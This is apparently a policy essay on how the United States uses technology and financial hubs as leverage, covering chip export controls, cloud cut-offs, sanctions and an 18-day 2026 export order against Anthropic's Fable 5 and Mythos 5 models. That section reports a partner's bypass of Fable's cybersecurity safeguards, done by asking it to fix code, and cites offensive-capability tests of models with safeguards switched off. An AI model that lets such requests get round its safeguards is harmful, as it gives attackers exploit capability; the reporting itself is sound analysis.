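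Supporters of the controls reply that China had decided to replace foreign chips long before the controls began. It set up a large state investment fund for the industry in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. On this view, selling chips now would give Chinese developers computing power without changing Beijing's plans. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the United States had to sustain its lead and that controls on chip-making equipment were crucial to that lead.

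Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best test so far of Huang's claim that American sales would keep China dependent, and it counts against him. The chip was better than anything China could make in quantity, and Chinese companies wanted it, but the government held back most of the shipments. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing preferred to build demand for its own chip industry. But by 2026 China had been through seven years of American restrictions, which may have made it cautious, and nobody can know whether it would have limited imports in the same way without the Huawei ban.

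The argument also applies differently to chips and machines. An Nvidia chip sold in China competes with a Huawei chip, so the sale may slow Huawei down even as it helps Chinese AI developers. A lithography machine sold to SMIC directly increases the number of chips Huawei can offer. A ban on machines also encourages Chinese toolmakers, but a new lithography machine takes much longer to develop than a new chip. Selling some chips and withholding the machines is therefore the best policy if the main concern is substitution. If the next few years of AI development matter most, it makes sense to withhold both, even if China becomes self-sufficient sooner as a result.

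## Can cloud services and AI models be switched off from abroad?

In 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the United States used the internet's hubs to watch other countries but had no legal way to make American companies cut those countries off. Since then foreigners have come to rely on those companies for much more than carrying internet traffic. Cloud providers rent out storage, software and computing power from their own data centres, and AI developers run models that customers use over the internet. Washington can use sanctions or export controls to forbid a company from supplying these services, and in June 2026 it used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of the most capable AI models.

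### Reading the data and stopping the service

The US government can compel American companies to produce records, as it did under PRISM, and cloud services have given those companies more records to produce. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt. American providers therefore cannot put European data out of US authorities' reach by building data centres in Europe.

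Customers can keep stored files private by encrypting them and holding the key themselves. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, mentioned this option to British MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Encryption does not prevent a cut-off, because the provider can close an account without reading its files. It also gives little protection to requests sent to an AI model on a developer's servers, because the model has to receive them in readable form.

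American sanctions could already interrupt online services in 2019. That October, the software company Adobe announced it would close every account in Venezuela to comply with a new American order, although the order targeted Venezuela's government. Adobe reversed its decision three weeks later, after the American government gave it a licence.

### The prosecutor, the refinery and the army unit

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court and the first of eleven court officials it sanctioned that year. American companies that provide technological services to a sanctioned person risk heavy fines, and their staff risk up to twenty years in prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

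It is still unclear who disabled Khan's account, and Microsoft's statements are hard to reconcile. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court, which leaves open what it did about Khan. A spokesperson referred to a process that "led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In February 2026 Milward told the British committee that the court itself had made the decision, but Microsoft later asked for this evidence to be corrected.

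Microsoft's lawyers have reportedly concluded that the company only provides a platform, and that each customer must decide whether a sanctioned employee may use it. If they are right, the International Criminal Court can choose whether to cut off a sanctioned official. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole court, which would remove that choice. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* describes how much of the court's work would then stop. The prosecutor's office stores and analyses its evidence on systems from two American companies, and the court needs software to pay its staff and run its security. The court has backed up evidence and confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company, but it still works with Microsoft.

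Microsoft, a US company, suspended its services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025. India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it. The suspension left employees unable to open their email or company data. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported, and asked the Delhi High Court to have the services restored. The court issued notice to Microsoft on a Monday, and Microsoft restored the services that Wednesday, before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft told Hydrocarbon Processing (2025) that it was still discussing the continuity of Nayara's service with the EU.

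Nayara got its services back quickly because Microsoft does business in India and an Indian court could hold it to its contract. A court in The Hague would have less influence over a cut-off ordered by Washington, because losing a Dutch lawsuit would hurt Microsoft less than breaking American sanctions law, and its executives live in the United States.

Microsoft has also cut off services to a customer when no government required it to. In September 2025 Smith told employees, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank, which the company's terms of service forbid. Without opening the unit's files, Microsoft found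 evidence supporting parts of the report in its own business records, including records of how much storage the unit used in the Netherlands. A provider can therefore learn a good deal about a customer even if the customer encrypts all its data. It can also stop a service faster than most governments could pass a law, and only its contracts and reputation restrain it.

To reassure European governments, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest any order to halt its European cloud operations, and to arrange for service to continue if it lost (Chan 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). Milward argued that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that buys its exports. The committee's chair replied that Washington had recently been threatening to invade Greenland.

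A company's promise to challenge an order in court gives customers little protection in the first weeks, because the company normally has to obey the order during the challenge. Software that keeps running without a connection protects them better. Microsoft sells a version of its cloud that customers can run disconnected on their own premises, but Milward said this works only for some tasks and for a limited period.

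### The AI Diffusion Rule

An AI model consists of its weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces, and the software that runs them. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run a copy. Most leading American developers keep their weights on servers they control or rent. Customers send requests through an API (a channel that lets one program use another), which the developer can close in minutes.

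The US government first tried to control AI models' weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Performing that many operations would take 25,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips about four months at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

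The rule also sorted countries into three groups for chip exports. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes them as eighteen close allies with preferential access, countries under arms embargoes with almost none, and all other countries, which faced caps on the computing power they could import. Allies in the capped group objected strongly. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Most of the rule's provisions stayed formally in place until the chip rule of November 2026 repealed them.

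The Diffusion Rule would not have stopped a bank in Warsaw from using an American model through an API, because the weights would not have moved, but the order of June 2026 blocked that kind of access.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that would use it to defend computer systems.

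A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licences.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The order covered, for example, a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Paris. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions.

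It did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally restricts a technology by publishing a rule, but it can instead tell a single company that certain exports need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once and need not be made public. The department had often done this with chips, usually to stop sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

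The two sides gave different accounts of what prompted the letter. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details.

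Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company argued that no developer can make a model immune to such bypasses, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

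Anthropic's later tests support its view of this bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. These are the company's own results, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, an independent security expert, who concluded that the export controls were harming American cybersecurity.

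The government still had grounds for concern. Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model, so a broader bypass could have given the public Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Officials could not know on June 12 how far the technique would extend. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Other facts point to a quarrel with Anthropic in particular. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These facts gave foreign customers reason to fear losing a service because its American supplier had fallen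 out with the White House, though they don't prove that the security concern was a pretext.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a group of trusted American organizations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 model, at the government's request, to partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had received no public order to do so.

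Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also caused more refusals of harmless programming requests. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

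Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as the closing of a chokepoint. It showed that Washington could close one, but the government demanded nothing from foreign users, so it was not using the order to coerce them. The order put pressure on Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at a valuation above $900 billion. Anthropic was much better off making its new commitments than facing a long ban on its best models, so the order easily satisfied the participation constraint.

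Those commitments also give Washington more information. Anthropic had already begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. It now promised to notify officials of significant patterns of misuse and to share its threat reports with them before publication. It did not promise to hand over customers' conversations in bulk. But a foreign ministry that uses an American model still has to consider that the provider keeps a record of its questions for a month and can receive legal demands for it.

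### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Applying either one to Anthropic assumes that the company was exporting something, and lawyers disagreed about what.

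Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities, with very different consequences:

| What the government would control | Whom it would affect | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mainly foreign employees of the developer, since customers never receive the weights | Small: weights are a clear example of technology |
| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Foreign users whose requests get past the filters | Moderate: the output must count as information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
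| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user | Large: remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export |

Export controls can affect foreign employees in the United States because the deemed-export rule treats showing them controlled technology as exporting it to their home countries. Permanent residents are exempt. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone could have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

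The order was written to stop all access, which is the hardest position to defend. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department itself concluded that a foreigner who uses American software remotely, without receiving the code or the technology behind it, is not receiving an export. Companies relied on those opinions when they built their cloud businesses. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring such use under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover remote use.

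The government's best reply is that Mythos, unlike ordinary software such as an accounting program, might give a foreign user the design of a cyberattack, and the law covers information as well as goods. That could justify blocking certain answers. It justifies a ban on all use, including by a Canadian who wants help with a contract, only if filters can't reliably separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

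Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's Smith thought officials had used export controls because they had no other regulatory tool. Whatever a court would have decided, the order took full effect within hours and lasted 18 days, so a government that needs only a short interruption does not have to win the legal argument. The chip rule of November 2026 avoids that argument because it restricts the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, and a chip shipped abroad is plainly an export.

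### How other governments reacted

The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. It barred hospitals and power companies in allied countries from using the models, just as it barred the Russian intelligence services. Anthropic had previously given about 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier version of Mythos so they could look for flaws in their own systems, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

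Two days after the order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said it showed what could happen with "overreliance on certain models". French president Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the G7 summit that week, raised the matter there with other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he wanted access through trusted partners. Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Some members of the European Parliament talked of an American "kill switch" and called for European AI.

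Carney wanted less dependence, while Macron's proposal would have secured access without ending it. A trusted-partner arrangement would give a country the best models today, but Washington would decide who counts as trusted, and the June 26 exemptions went to American organizations first.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models offer another way to avoid being cut off. Once a foreign government has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines, a letter to the developer cannot end its access. *The open-weight paradox* notes that even the Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. A licence requirement would have achieved little for files that anyone can copy. Critics of the June order thought it would send customers to these models, the best of which are Chinese. Niels Provos, a former head of security teams at Google, said in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models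 Hand China a Window* that the order gave companies everywhere an incentive to switch. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the outage helped Chinese developers.

An open-weight model gives less protection the further it trails the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) puts the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

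For most office work, a cut-off that sets a user back three months is an inconvenience. In terms of the participation constraint, the user's outside option is nearly as good as access, so threatening to withdraw access can extract very little. Switching gives the threat some added force, since a company has to rebuild and retest whatever it built around the old model.

In cybersecurity a few months can matter a great deal, because an attacker with the better model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. British and American government testers examined an earlier version, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report their results:

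| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent flaws in a browser component for which the model achieved full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. An ordinary customer would get less from these models, so the practical gap for a foreign company was probably smaller than the figures suggest. The figures are a better guide for a government that would otherwise have Mythos, with its lighter safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, which makes it useful both to defenders who need to test their systems and to criminals.

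Countries that use open-weight models still depend on chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least ten. Ten would cost about $270,000 at the price reported in late 2025, before counting servers, electricity and the extra memory needed to run the model. A ministry can afford that, but serving a whole country's companies takes many thousands of chips, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington some control over their sale. A country that already has the chips is much safer, because they keep working after a ban on new sales. A company that runs Kimi on a rented American cloud gains little, because it can still lose access to that cloud.

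Woodward and Rogoyski compare today's situation with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The restrictions failed because people could copy the software at almost no cost, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. Copying helps less now because a frontier model needs expensive machines and falls behind within months, whereas an encryption program ran on any personal computer and stayed useful for years.

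Users therefore also depend on the developers to keep publishing. A later CEPA article attributes part of open models' appeal to the fact that no country can suddenly ban their use. A government can ban its own residents from using a model, but it cannot disable copies abroad. It can, however, stop its companies from publishing the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might do so if, for example, attackers turned Chinese models against Chinese interests. A country that relied on Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep its copy, but if closed models kept improving at their present pace, that copy would go from three months behind them to about 15 months behind after a year.

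## Does the leverage work, and does it last?

Cutting a country off from a hub can harm its economy, change its government's policy, or deter other governments from acting as it did. A threat can make a government back down before any harm is done, and sanctions can impoverish a country for years without changing what its government does. Fishman points out that some sanctions are meant only to express disapproval, and that others, such as the chip controls on China, are meant to weaken an adversary whether or not it changes its policy.

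### How often sanctions change policy

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). They studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and split some by target or goal to get 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called 9 or more a success. Since 4 × 2 is only 8, a success needs at least a 3 on both scales. A 9 means only that sanctions helped to achieve part of a goal.

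| Goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratization | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a military power | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

An earlier edition had found a similar rate, with 40 successes in 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined those 40 and accepted only five as successes. Of the other 35, he concluded that 18 were settled by the use or threat of force, eight showed no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear. That leaves a success rate of about 4 percent.

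Much of the disagreement is about how to treat cases in which a government faced both sanctions and military force. Pape asked whether sanctions work without force, which is what matters to a government hoping to avoid a war. Hufbauer and colleagues credited sanctions for contributing to a wider campaign, but they concede that sanctions seldom achieve much toward the most ambitious goals unless backed by force or the threat of it.

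Pape also defined sanctions narrowly, leaving out trade wars (disputes over the terms of trade) and economic warfare (attempts to weaken an enemy's military capacity). Under that definition, China's success in using rare earths to get American tariffs reduced would not count, because it would be part of a trade war.

Later figures are closer to those of Hufbauer and colleagues than to Pape's. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) reports an academic consensus that conventional trade and financial sanctions succeed about 40 percent of the time, and most targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods, about 20 percent. An update of the Hufbauer figures, published by Cato Unbound, suggests that even modest goals have become harder to achieve. Sanctions with such goals succeeded in 7 of 11 cases before 1970 and in 16 of 35 between 1970 and 2014.

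None of these rates directly measures the power of a hub. Most of the older cases involved ordinary trade or aid. The counts also tend to miss the most effective threats, because a government that gives in quietly may leave no public record. To help correct for this, one newer database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, includes threats that were never carried out among its 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005.

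Control of a hub could even reduce how often coercion succeeds. Drezner argues that it makes coercion easier to attempt and less dependent on allies, so governments try it more often, but the conditions for success stay much the same. Sanctions work best when the demand is clear and the two sides do not expect to be in conflict again. A government that expects more conflict worries that giving in now will weaken it next time. States are therefore most eager to sanction the adversaries that are least likely to give in. In the 1970s, by contrast, mild American pressure made South Korea and Taiwan, both allies, give up plans for nuclear reprocessing plants.

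### Iran and Russia

Sanctions did great harm to Iran and, for a time, changed its policy. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief, which CNAS counts as a success. Sanctions were only part of the reason. Iranians had elected a president in 2013 who promised to ease the country's isolation, and Washington had dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, which made the participation constraint easier to satisfy.

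The 2018 sanctions used the same hubs, but Iran made no comparable concession. The Trump administration demanded more, including an end to Iran's support for armed groups abroad. It had also reimposed sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with the agreement. The participation constraint assumes that complying will preserve access, and Iran now had reason to doubt that it would. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in 2019. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The 2018 sanctions did work on European companies, which left Iran although their governments wanted them to stay.

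In early 2022 the Biden administration tried to deter Russia from invading Ukraine by warning of "swift and severe consequences", but Russia invaded anyway. The sanctions that followed did not end the war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* calls them among the strongest financial sanctions possible and argues that they did not hinder Russia's ability to fight, because Russia needed neither its frozen reserves nor foreign loans as long as it could sell oil. The Russian economy shrank by 1 to 2 percent in 2022 and grew in 2023 and 2024, helped by military spending. The sanctions still made trade slower and more expensive, and nobody can know how much more Russia would have spent on the war without them.

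It is harder to say whether the treatment of Russia deterred anyone else. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a statistical study of military conflicts, which found that sanctions on one party made both that country and others in a similar position somewhat less likely to start new conflicts over the next five years. The obvious case today is China, which has not invaded Taiwan but may have many reasons for that. Fishman points out that deterring China and weakening it require opposite policies. The United States could deter an invasion by letting China become dependent on American technology and threatening to withdraw it. Cutting off the technology now would weaken China but leave the United States with less to threaten.

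### How targets escape

A government that expects a cut-off can prepare for it. After the sanctions of 2014, Russia's central bank built SPFS, a messaging system that does the same job as SWIFT. It carried about 13 million messages in 2020, roughly a third of what SWIFT carried on an average day that year. At the start of 2024 it had 557 members, about 160 of them foreign. Russia has published little about SPFS traffic since the invasion, so the current volume is uncertain. SPFS is most useful inside Russia, where banks excluded from SWIFT can still use it to send one another instructions.

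The United States and the EU have tried to prevent the spread of SPFS, which is meant to protect Russian banks from financial cutoffs. In June 2024 the EU banned its companies operating outside Russia from connecting to it. That November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could expose them to sanctions, so a bank in Dubai, for example, would risk losing its access to dollars if it joined.

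China's system, CIPS, launched in 2015, is much larger, and it settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. It has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries, according to Fishman. In 2024 it handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion), or roughly $100 billion per working day, about a twentieth of what CHIPS settles in dollars. Many participants still send their instructions through SWIFT, so CIPS reduces their exposure to American banks more than their exposure to SWIFT.

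Fishman sees CIPS as insurance. China wants a system it could expand quickly if it lost access to dollars, and it does not need that system to replace the dollar everywhere. China has also developed a digital version of the yuan and mBridge, a platform on which central banks can settle payments directly. How well this insurance would work depends on how many of China's trading partners would accept yuan in a crisis, which cannot be inferred from CIPS's current volume.

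Changing currencies also creates problems. Before the invasion, Russia received more than four-fifths of its export earnings in dollars, euros and other currencies of countries that later sanctioned it. By late 2024 the share had fallen to about a fifth. But a currency is useful only if the seller can spend it. Russia sold far more to India than it bought there, and its foreign minister said in May 2023 that Russia had accumulated billions of rupees it could not use. Dollars are easier to spend because almost anyone will accept them.

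Clayton and colleagues estimate that Russia's preparations roughly halved the American-led coalition's financial power over it between 2014 and 2021. By their formula, the average country could halve the coalition's power over it by buying half as much of its financial services abroad, or by reducing the coalition's share of its foreign purchases from 78 to about 55 percent.

Clayton and colleagues think these preparations partly explain why the sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect. Continued oil sales are another explanation, and the estimate cannot separate the two. The preparations also had a large gap, since Europe could still reach many of the reserves that Russia had moved out of dollars.

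Gradual sanctions are easier to escape because the target has time to find other suppliers and routes before the next measure. Fishman therefore thinks governments are rarely wise to increase pressure in small steps. Adapting to sanctions has become a profession in Russia, where a leading university now offers a master's degree in avoiding them.

### GPS, Galileo and a failed payment channel

Allies can also reduce their dependence on a hub by building their own. The American military runs the GPS satellite navigation system, which anyone can use for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and after that it could still deny the signal to a region in wartime. European governments worried about depending on a service they did not control, and in 2002 they agreed to fund their own system, Galileo. The Pentagon had objected because it feared that an enemy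 could use Galileo's signals while the United States was jamming GPS.

The two sides settled the dispute in 2004. The EU agreed to move Galileo's signals to frequencies where the United States could jam them without jamming its own military signal, and both agreed to make their civilian signals compatible. Galileo opened for general use in December 2016, years late. By then the EU had taken over the funding from a private consortium that collapsed, and had committed about €10 billion to satellite navigation.

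Galileo shows that allies can replace a hub service, but navigation is an unusually easy case. A phone can use GPS and Galileo at the same time, and its owner does not need anyone else to switch, whereas a payment system is useful only if the other party's bank has joined too.

Europe's attempt to create an alternative payment channel went badly. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to help European firms trade with Iran without sending money through American banks. It would match exports against imports, so that a European buyer of Iranian goods would pay a European seller and no money would cross the border. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical supplies, in March 2020, and its shareholders decided to close it in 2023. Companies that sold in America stayed away because they still feared secondary sanctions, and Iran had little to sell to Europe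 once European firms stopped buying its oil.

An alternative can also become a hub itself. When Britain left the EU, it lost access to Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces, although British companies had helped build the system.

### When self-protection spreads

A country that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to everyone who stays. Clayton and colleagues show how this can lead to a "fragmentation doom loop".

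In their model, governments first decide how much to rely on the hub, and the hub holder then demands as much as it can, leaving the target with no more than its outside option. A government that foresees this gains only by improving its outside option, not the shared system, so it subsidizes a domestic system and restricts use of the foreign one. It ignores the loss this causes to other countries.

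Suppose ten countries share a payment system, and each gains €1 billion a year for each other country that uses it, or €9 billion in all. Country A could gain only €8.5 billion from a domestic system, so it stays. Then the hub holder threatens one of A's neighbours, and A decides that the safety of having its own system is worth another €1 billion. It leaves, gaining €0.5 billion and costing the other nine countries €1 billion each.

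The remaining members now get €8 billion each. If country B's domestic system is worth €8.5 billion to it, B leaves too, and the value of membership drops to €7 billion. Country C, with an alternative worth €7.5 billion, leaves next. If the other countries' alternatives are worth €6.5 billion, €5.5 billion and so on down to €0.5 billion, they all leave in turn. The ten countries together start with €90 billion a year and end up with €49 billion, not counting the value A puts on safety.

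The outcome depends heavily on how good the alternatives are. If B's domestic system were worth €7.9 billion, B would stay and only A would leave. Clayton and colleagues reach the extreme result in the payments version of their model, where every country abandons the shared system. But they assume that each domestic system works only at home. Countries that leave together and share a new system keep much of the benefit, which is why Fishman recommends that allies coordinate. Under one American proposal, for example, allies would set minimum prices for critical minerals and agree to buy them from one another.

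The model also implies that a hub holder can gain by limiting its own power. In the earlier example, a bank earns €100 million a year with access to dollars and €70 million without it, so the hub holder can demand up to €30 million, leaving the bank with €70 million. If the bank could spend €5 million a year on an alternative that let it earn €90 million without dollars, the hub holder could then demand only €10 million. The bank would keep €85 million after paying for the alternative, so it would build it.

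If the hub holder could bind itself never to demand more than €14 million, the bank would keep €86 million without building anything. The bank would be slightly better off, and the hub holder would get €14 million instead of €10 million. Clayton and colleagues interpret the international rules the United States helped create after the Second World War partly in this way. In their view, the rules limited what the United States could do to other countries, which encouraged those countries to depend on it.

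It is hard to make the promise believable. American presidents can impose sanctions for almost any reason, and each one this century has done so at roughly twice the rate of the one before. Fishman therefore wants Congress to restrict sanctions on treaty allies and to put whole sectors off limits to sanctions it hasn't approved, as the law already does to some extent for food, medicine and informational materials. A president could not reverse such a law alone, though a later Congress could.

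### Can the dollar be overused?

Farrell and Newman expect overuse of this leverage to drive countries out of a network, since they stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Losing American allies would do the most damage, because adversaries such as China and Russia rely less on these networks and already saw them as a threat. Drezner also warns that the United States could lose its central position by abusing it. In 2016 the US treasury secretary, Jack Lew, warned against overusing sanctions.

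So far the dollar has held up well, despite two decades of such use.

| Share of world total | Dollar | Euro | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks' foreign currency reserves, latest figures | 57% | about 20% | about 2% |
| Foreign exchange trades, April 2025 (shares add up to 200%) | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Value of payments sent over SWIFT, January 2025 | 50% | 22% | 4% |

The dollar's share of SWIFT payments was 39 percent at the end of 2020 and was higher after the West froze Russia's reserves. Fishman attributes this partly to the main Western powers acting together. Someone who feared a freeze had no reason to move from dollars to euros, pounds or yen, because the governments behind those currencies had joined in. The dollar's share of SWIFT payments also somewhat overstates its position, since payments that move to China's CIPS or Russia's SPFS are no longer counted. Changes in how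 euro-area banks send messages may also have raised the dollar's share by lowering the euro's.

The dollar's share of reserves has moved the other way, though slowly. It was about 71 percent in 2000 and has fallen by roughly half a percentage point a year. Much of the decline came long before the largest sanctions, and a good part of the money went into smaller currencies such as those of Canada and Australia, both American allies. These figures leave out gold, however, which a country can keep at home, where no foreign government can freeze it. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of the three years after the invasion of Ukraine.

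In 2021, Drezner described Russian, Chinese and European efforts to move away from the dollar as "fitful at best and feeble at worst". That judgment would still be reasonable for the world as a whole, but not for Russia, which has largely left the dollar. Global averages hide this because Russia is a small part of the total. The United States can therefore lose leverage first over the countries most likely to face sanctions, while the dollar remains dominant everywhere else.

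China's experience with rare earths suggests that the decline can be slow. China held back exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Drezner judges that this weakened its coercive power in the long run, because Japan and others developed new sources. Fifteen years later, China still controlled enough of the supply to stop car factories in the United States and Japan. Japan had reduced its dependence, but most other countries had not.

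The evidence supports the view that overuse drives targets away, but it does not yet show that overuse drives everyone away. A European move away from the dollar would matter most, because the euro already has the open markets and reliable courts that the yuan lacks. The president of the European Central Bank describes a planned digital euro as a matter of European sovereignty. If European banks could do most of their business without dollars, the threat that made SWIFT disconnect Iran in 2018 would be much weaker.

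### The Strait of Hormuz

Farrell and Newman used oil as their example of a market without a hub. But in 2026, Iran caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Farrell and Newman discussed the strait alongside SWIFT in an interview with Krugman that September.

About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began in February, Iran hit a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles, and shipping companies stopped sending others. Traffic fell from around 150 ships a day to fewer than 20, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Lessons from the Strait of Hormuz crisis*, and the price of oil climbed toward $120 a barrel. Members of the International Energy Agency released 400 million barrels from their reserves, only as much oil as normally passes through the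 strait in 20 days.

Farrell and Newman argued that oil buyers can switch producers. But switching protects a buyer only if the other producers can deliver. When a fifth of the supply is stuck, all buyers compete for the rest, and the price rises even for countries that never bought oil from the Gulf. The oil study they relied on had allowed for this. As the Rising Powers Initiative summarizes the study, the potential for coercion differs between production, transport and refining, and the United States owes its dominance to its position at sea.

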